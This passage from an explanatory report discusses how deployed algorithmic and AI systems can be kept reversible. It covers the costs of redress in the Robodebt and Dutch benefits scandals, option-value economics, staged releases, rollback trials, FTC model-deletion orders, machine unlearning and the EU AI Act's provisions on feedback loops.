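| Progress of compensation | First payments in 2022, more due from late 2026 | Government aims to finish by the end of 2027 |
| Cost | A$587 million in compensation, apart from refunds, and up to A$73.5 million in new legal and administrative costs | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of €11.6 billion set aside |

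In Australia, repair has already taken longer than the scheme lasted. The Dutch repair will be shorter than the period of wrongful demands if it finishes on time, but it has cost far more per person. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what the government had spent on the repair. That spending also covers further damages, help with debts, wider support for families and the staff who run it.

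Repair costs so much partly because officials have to look at each case individually. Robodebt's formula could produce a debt from two numbers already on file, but working out what a wrongful debt did to a family takes documents, interviews and often a lawyer. Mistakes in that process create further work. The Dutch authorities at first failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom they later accepted as victims, about a third of the total. Courts set the repair agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. By early 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional losses, and the government had settled 3,300 of those claims.

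Some of the damage cannot be repaired at any price. Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death. Members of parliament asked how many Dutch victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, and the government said it could not give a number. Its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), lists helping families move beyond the injustice as one of the operation's aims, alongside compensation. The harm from both scandals is therefore strictly irreversible for some people and irreversible in practice for nearly everyone else, because undoing it has taken far more effort than causing it.

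Most people harmed by an automated system never receive redress. *The Fall of an Algorithm* found that owners who withdraw a system seldom review its past decisions. Redress on the Australian or Dutch scale took years of pressure from courts, inquiries and parliament, so a low bill for redress may only mean that nobody has made the owner pay.

### Dependence at work

Companies that use AI at work face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI now moves its business and university customers to its newest models automatically. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose procedures rely on an older model can keep it for a limited time while they adapt, for instance to update customised chatbots or finish current projects. The offer suggests that some organisations can't change models immediately, even when the replacement is more capable and comes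 from the same supplier.

Access to an old model helps a company if the new one behaves differently, but not if the supplier's whole service fails. Catherine Menon, another of the experts who spoke to Science Media Centre, warned that health workers used to AI might do worse than they did before they had it if a cyberattack or computer fault suddenly cut it off. People usually have time to prepare for a planned withdrawal, such as a legal ban on rental software, but not for an outage.

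The number of people who use AI is a poor predictor of how disruptive losing it would be. A firm whose staff use a chatbot every day might barely notice its absence if they can do the work themselves in about the same time. Another firm might use AI for a single task and be unable to operate without it, because the people who used to do that task have left.

Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 claims a week and has ten clerks who can each handle 100. It buys an AI system that lets five clerks do all the work, and the other five leave. If the system then fails, the remaining clerks can handle only 500 claims a week, so the backlog grows by 500 a week. If they are also out of practice and work a fifth slower, it grows by 600. If hiring and training replacements takes 13 weeks, between 6,500 and 7,800 claims will be waiting by the time the company has ten fully skilled clerks again.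 Ten clerks can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog won't shrink. Twelve would need another 33 to 39 weeks to clear it.

Most of the backlog comes from the missing staff, not from lost skill. Regular practice without AI would have kept the five clerks fast, but reduced the backlog only from 7,800 claims to 6,500. To reduce it much further, the company would have to keep spare staff or arrange to borrow them, which would use up part of the savings that made the AI worth buying. A second AI supplier might be cheaper, provided the clerks had tried its system on real claims before they needed it.

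## How can a deployed model be kept reversible?

Spare staff, archived models and regular practice without AI all cost money before anything goes wrong. Whether they are worth the cost depends on what the operator might learn later and how expensive acting on that knowledge would then be. Economists worked out this calculation in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

### The value of waiting

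Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that a project can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. The OECD lists three conditions for this: uncertainty about the result, an action that nobody can reverse, and a chance to learn more before taking it. In a 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies' investments.

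Suppose a company can deploy a model now or in a year. Deploying now earns 4 immediately. Later, the model either proves good (probability 0.7) and earns another 10, or proves bad (probability 0.3) and loses 20. If the company waits, it gives up the 4 but learns which kind of model it has before deciding.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then deploy only a good model | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
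| Deploy now with no way back | 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 5 |
| Deploy now and undo a bad model at cost c | 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × c | 11 − 0.3c |

Deploying now is better than waiting only if c, the cost of undoing the deployment, is below about 13.3. If c is 15, a company that had already deployed a bad model would still pay to undo it, because keeping it would cost 20, but the company would have done better to wait. A safeguard that cuts c from 15 to 5 raises the value of the company's best choice from 7 to 9.5, so it is worth up to 2.5. A safeguard that cuts c from 30 to 15 is worth nothing, because the company should wait either way.

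A model usually becomes harder to undo as people come to depend on it. If the loss from undoing it, c, is 2 on the first day and grows by 1 a month, deploying now is better than waiting only if any problem would be discovered within about eleven months.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the environmental and business versions of the theory are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) works out the exact connection. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who waits. Without new information, the company would still deploy next year and expect only 1 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), so learning is worth 7 − 1 = 6. The business version measures the net gain from waiting, which is 7 − 5 = 2.

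Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model finds tumours that doctors miss, some patients' cancers will become untreatable while the hospital waits. If this harm exceeds 2, deploying now is the better choice even if the deployment can't be reversed. The old process may also have its own feedback loop, like the lender's files on self-employed applicants, and a delay leaves that loop in place. And if competitors deploy similar models anyway, the market may change even if one company waits.

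### Releasing in stages

A company learns little by waiting if the effects arise only from use, as they do in a feedback loop. Waiting would then be worth only 1, compared with 5 for deploying at once. A small release can supply the missing information. Suppose the company gives the model to a tenth of its customers, can't undo the effects on them, and learns from those customers whether the model is good. It earns 0.4 at once, expects to gain 7 from the chance that the model is good, and expects to lose 0.6 from the chance that it is bad (0.3 × 2). The total is 6.8, which is almost as good as waiting for free information.

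A staged release also preserves places where the old process still runs, though customers in the later stages wait longer for a good model. The main danger is moving too fast. A release that starts with 1 per cent of users and doubles every month reaches everyone in seven months, but most of the rise in German petrol margins appeared only after a year. Those margins rose only where every station in a small market had adopted the software, so a trial at one station per town would have missed the rise. Some early stages therefore need to cover whole towns or markets.

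*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that simulates a feedback loop before deployment, which can help a developer decide what to watch. The developer lists the choices it controls, such as a lender's approval threshold, and the facts it can't control, such as how far a default lowers someone's credit score. The tool simulates many random histories for each combination and ranks the factors by their effect on long-term fairness. The developer doesn't need an exact model of the world, because the aim is to find the factors that matter most. To study reversibility, the tool would also have to simulate switching the model off.

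### Preserving evidence

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that the data at a stable point give no reason to doubt the current model, but in general don't show how another model would perform if deployed. Random exploration collects some of the missing evidence. Suppose a lender earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $850 on a default, so that it breaks even at a default rate of 15 per cent. Of the 10,000 applicants it would otherwise reject each year, it lends to 200 chosen at random. If a quarter of them default, the programme costs the lender $20,000 a year and measures the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 6 percentage points. It also harms about 50 borrowers, who will end up with a default on their records.

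Exploration shows how rejected applicants would have repaid, but not what would happen without the model. To measure that, the operator needs a group that the model has never affected. If a company keeps 5,000 of its 100,000 customers away from the model, it can measure the model's effect on an outcome that occurs 30 per cent of the time to within about 1.3 percentage points. Those customers lose any benefit the model brings. The model may also still affect them indirectly, for example when software used by other landlords raises rents across a city. In such cases the operator has to set aside whole towns, which gives a much less precise estimate for the same number of people. The operator has to set the group aside before launch, because nobody can recreate an unexposed group once everyone has used the model.

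Recording how a model influences its data can help developers undo that influence later. With each new piece of data, the operator can store the version of the model in use, its prediction, the decision that followed, whether a person overrode it, and how likely each possible decision was. For instance, correcting patrol records that cover some areas more than others requires knowing how likely each area was to get a patrol. A later developer can use these records to reweight the affected data or leave them out. Leaving them out makes estimates less precise. If the model influenced 80 per cent of the data, the random error in an estimate from the rest is about 2.2 times as large as in an estimate from all the data. The records also can't identify people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and a detailed history of decisions about individuals creates a privacy risk.

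Time limits on stored data remove old mistakes, but they can also destroy the evidence needed to find them. Under a three-year limit, a company that has used a model for three years has no data left from before the model was deployed. As with patrol records, deleting old data can make the loop harder to escape if all the new data result from the model's decisions. A sensible compromise is to let the data used for retraining expire but keep a separate, protected sample from before deployment. That sample becomes less useful as conditions change, and privacy law may require the company to delete parts of it.

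### Keeping a manual fallback

A written plan for working without a model is worth little if nobody has tried it. Working without the model for a day as practice can reveal that a form no longer exists or that only one employee remembers the procedure. It also helps prevent the loss of skill that worries some doctors.

The insurance company could keep its five clerks in practice by having them work without AI one day a month. This would leave 100 of that day's 200 claims unprocessed, a modest loss of a little over 2 per cent of the month's work.

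European ethics guidelines cited in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) suggest falling back from a learned model to fixed rules or human involvement. Either fallback can keep a service running, but the old model still influences it if the rules or staff rely on records that the model shaped.

### Testing a rollback

Even with the old software, clean data and trained staff, an operator may not know whether removing the model would restore the earlier state. The most direct test is to turn the model on in some places, turn it off again and keep measuring. The X experiment did not include this test, so it left open whether the feed's effect on attitudes would fade.

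A lender could randomly divide its towns into three groups. One never gets the model, another keeps it throughout, and the third uses it for a year, then returns to the old process. Comparing the third group with the first shows how much of the model's effect remains, while the second shows what would have happened without the rollback. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, the later Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI. If the trial had also followed similar doctors who never had AI, it could have shown whether ordinary practice was hiding a loss of skill.

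The follow-up has to be long. Suppose that when the lender switches the model off, applications from self-employed people are 8 per cent lower than in the towns that never had it. The table shows two ways this shortfall could change.

| Months after switching off | Shortfall if it fades completely | Shortfall if a quarter of it remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
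| 12 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The two cases are identical at three months, and at six months random variation could easily hide the difference. Only the later measurements show whether the effect is fading slowly on its own or will stay until someone acts.

The lender should measure new applications and new approvals, not the total number of loans. It should test how well loan officers make decisions without the model. It could also train one model on data from the towns that rolled the old model back and another on data from the towns that never had it. If the two give different predictions for the same applicants, the old model may still be affecting the data. The lender should also record how much time and money the rollback took, so that it can estimate c from real data.

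The lender could switch some towns back after three months and others after a year. If the effect lasts longer in the second group, the lender learns how quickly it is losing the chance to reverse the model.

Even a good trial can make a full rollback look easier than it would be. A town that gives up the model can borrow experienced staff from towns that never had it, but once the whole company has adopted the model, there are no such towns left. The trial also exposes some people to effects that may turn out to be permanent, which is a reason to keep it small. It is still worth running if the alternative is to expose everyone.

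### Ordering companies to delete models

Regulators have mostly tried to reverse the misuse of data by ordering companies to delete data and models. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, created this remedy in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the consumer information it had collected and "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the models it had developed from users' uploads.

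Such an order takes away something the company gained from data it should not have used, but it does much less for people the model has already harmed. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for possible shoplifters, and its employees recorded thousands of false matches, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. In 2023 the FTC proposed an order requiring the company to delete the images and any algorithms built on them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for five years. These measures could prevent more false matches, but they couldn't undo the harm to customers whom staff had already wrongly suspected of theft.

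*Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for courts and litigators dealing with harm from social media and chatbots, lists deletion under "Harm Prevention", one of its three categories of remedy. This category fits because deletion mainly affects what happens afterward.

Model deletion can also be excessive. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that it would be a disproportionate remedy in cases such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Any one source may have contributed little to a model that millions of people use, and all of them would lose the model if it were deleted.

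The FTC now seems less inclined to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that deletion was a common remedy in privacy settlements under the agency's former chair, Lina Khan. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. A settlement with the dating site OkCupid, announced the same day, required no deletion.

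That April, the AI company Clarifai nevertheless told the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos of OkCupid users and the facial recognition models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). It had received the photos in 2014, so any effects of the models had up to twelve years to spread.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data without discarding the whole model. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that, under the strictest definition, the result must be indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without those data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues call this aim untraining and distinguish it from removing a whole concept or behaviour that those data represent. For instance,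 a company could remove the influence of ten insulting messages on a chatbot without making the chatbot any less insulting.

Even perfectly removing someone's data from a trained model would not undo a feedback loop. Suppose a lender's model, trained partly on Alice's records, rejects Bob, who then borrows elsewhere at a high interest rate and defaults. Alice later asks the lender to delete her data, and the lender retrains the model without them. Bob's default is still on file, and the new model lowers his score because of it. Retraining gives the lender the model it would have built from the remaining data alone, but the old model's decisions have already affected those data.

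*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) points out that unlearning a deleted example is incomplete if examples resembling it remain, because they have a similar effect on the model. A feedback loop can produce many such examples, as when a chatbot's phrases turn up on thousands of web pages.

Deletion can create a privacy problem too. If a company publishes a total of 500, deletes Alice's entry and publishes a new total of 460, anyone can work out that Alice's number was 40. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few people's data could use deletions to reconstruct nearly everyone else's. The result covers any deletion method that meets a particular definition, including perfect retraining without the deleted data.

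*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) stresses that unlearning controls only the model, not what people do with its outputs. Unlearning also cannot reverse a decision that someone has already based on those outputs.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness and many used in hiring or policing. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and must address any loops that do occur (European Commission's *Article 15*). The same article lists backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust but does not require them.

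The Act's clause on feedback loops has a large gap. Nolte and colleagues read it as covering only systems that update themselves continuously, not models trained once on a fixed set of data. They argue that a developer may still have to address loops around a fixed model, because these can reduce its accuracy, which the Act regulates separately. A lender's model that is retrained once a year does not clearly fit either case.

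The Act also requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system, as appropriate, if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules (European Commission's *Article 20*). The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. These duties don't require it to reopen past decisions or check whether the system's effects have faded.

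None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The current dates are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| High-risk system | When the duties on feedback loops and withdrawal apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
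| Systems released before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems is a weakness because the systems in use longest have had the most time to change people's habits and records. A private lender could keep an old scoring system indefinitely if it avoided significant design changes.

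The amendment does make some loops easier to investigate. Companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct certain harmful biases when strictly necessary, and the text specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. But this permission does not oblige them to look for such biases. The EU's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check their compliance, which could preserve evidence about a loop.

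The United States and Britain have no close equivalent to the clause on feedback loops. The FTC acts mainly after a company has allegedly treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and Meador described the OkCupid settlement as law enforcement, "very different from ex-ante regulations". The British government's 2023 white paper on AI set out principles for existing regulators, one of which is that people should be able to contest harmful decisions and seek redress. Those principles have no legal force of their own and do not mention rollback tests.

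None of these rules requires an operator to produce evidence that a model's effects can be reversed. The EU comes closest, but a company could comply with the EU's withdrawal rule by switching off a system whose effects would last for years. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, including "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but only after the damage has happened.

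The European Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after release, and the Commission has to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers how long a system's effects last after it is switched off, and whether they have kept a group unexposed to the system or run a trial that switches it on and then off to find out.
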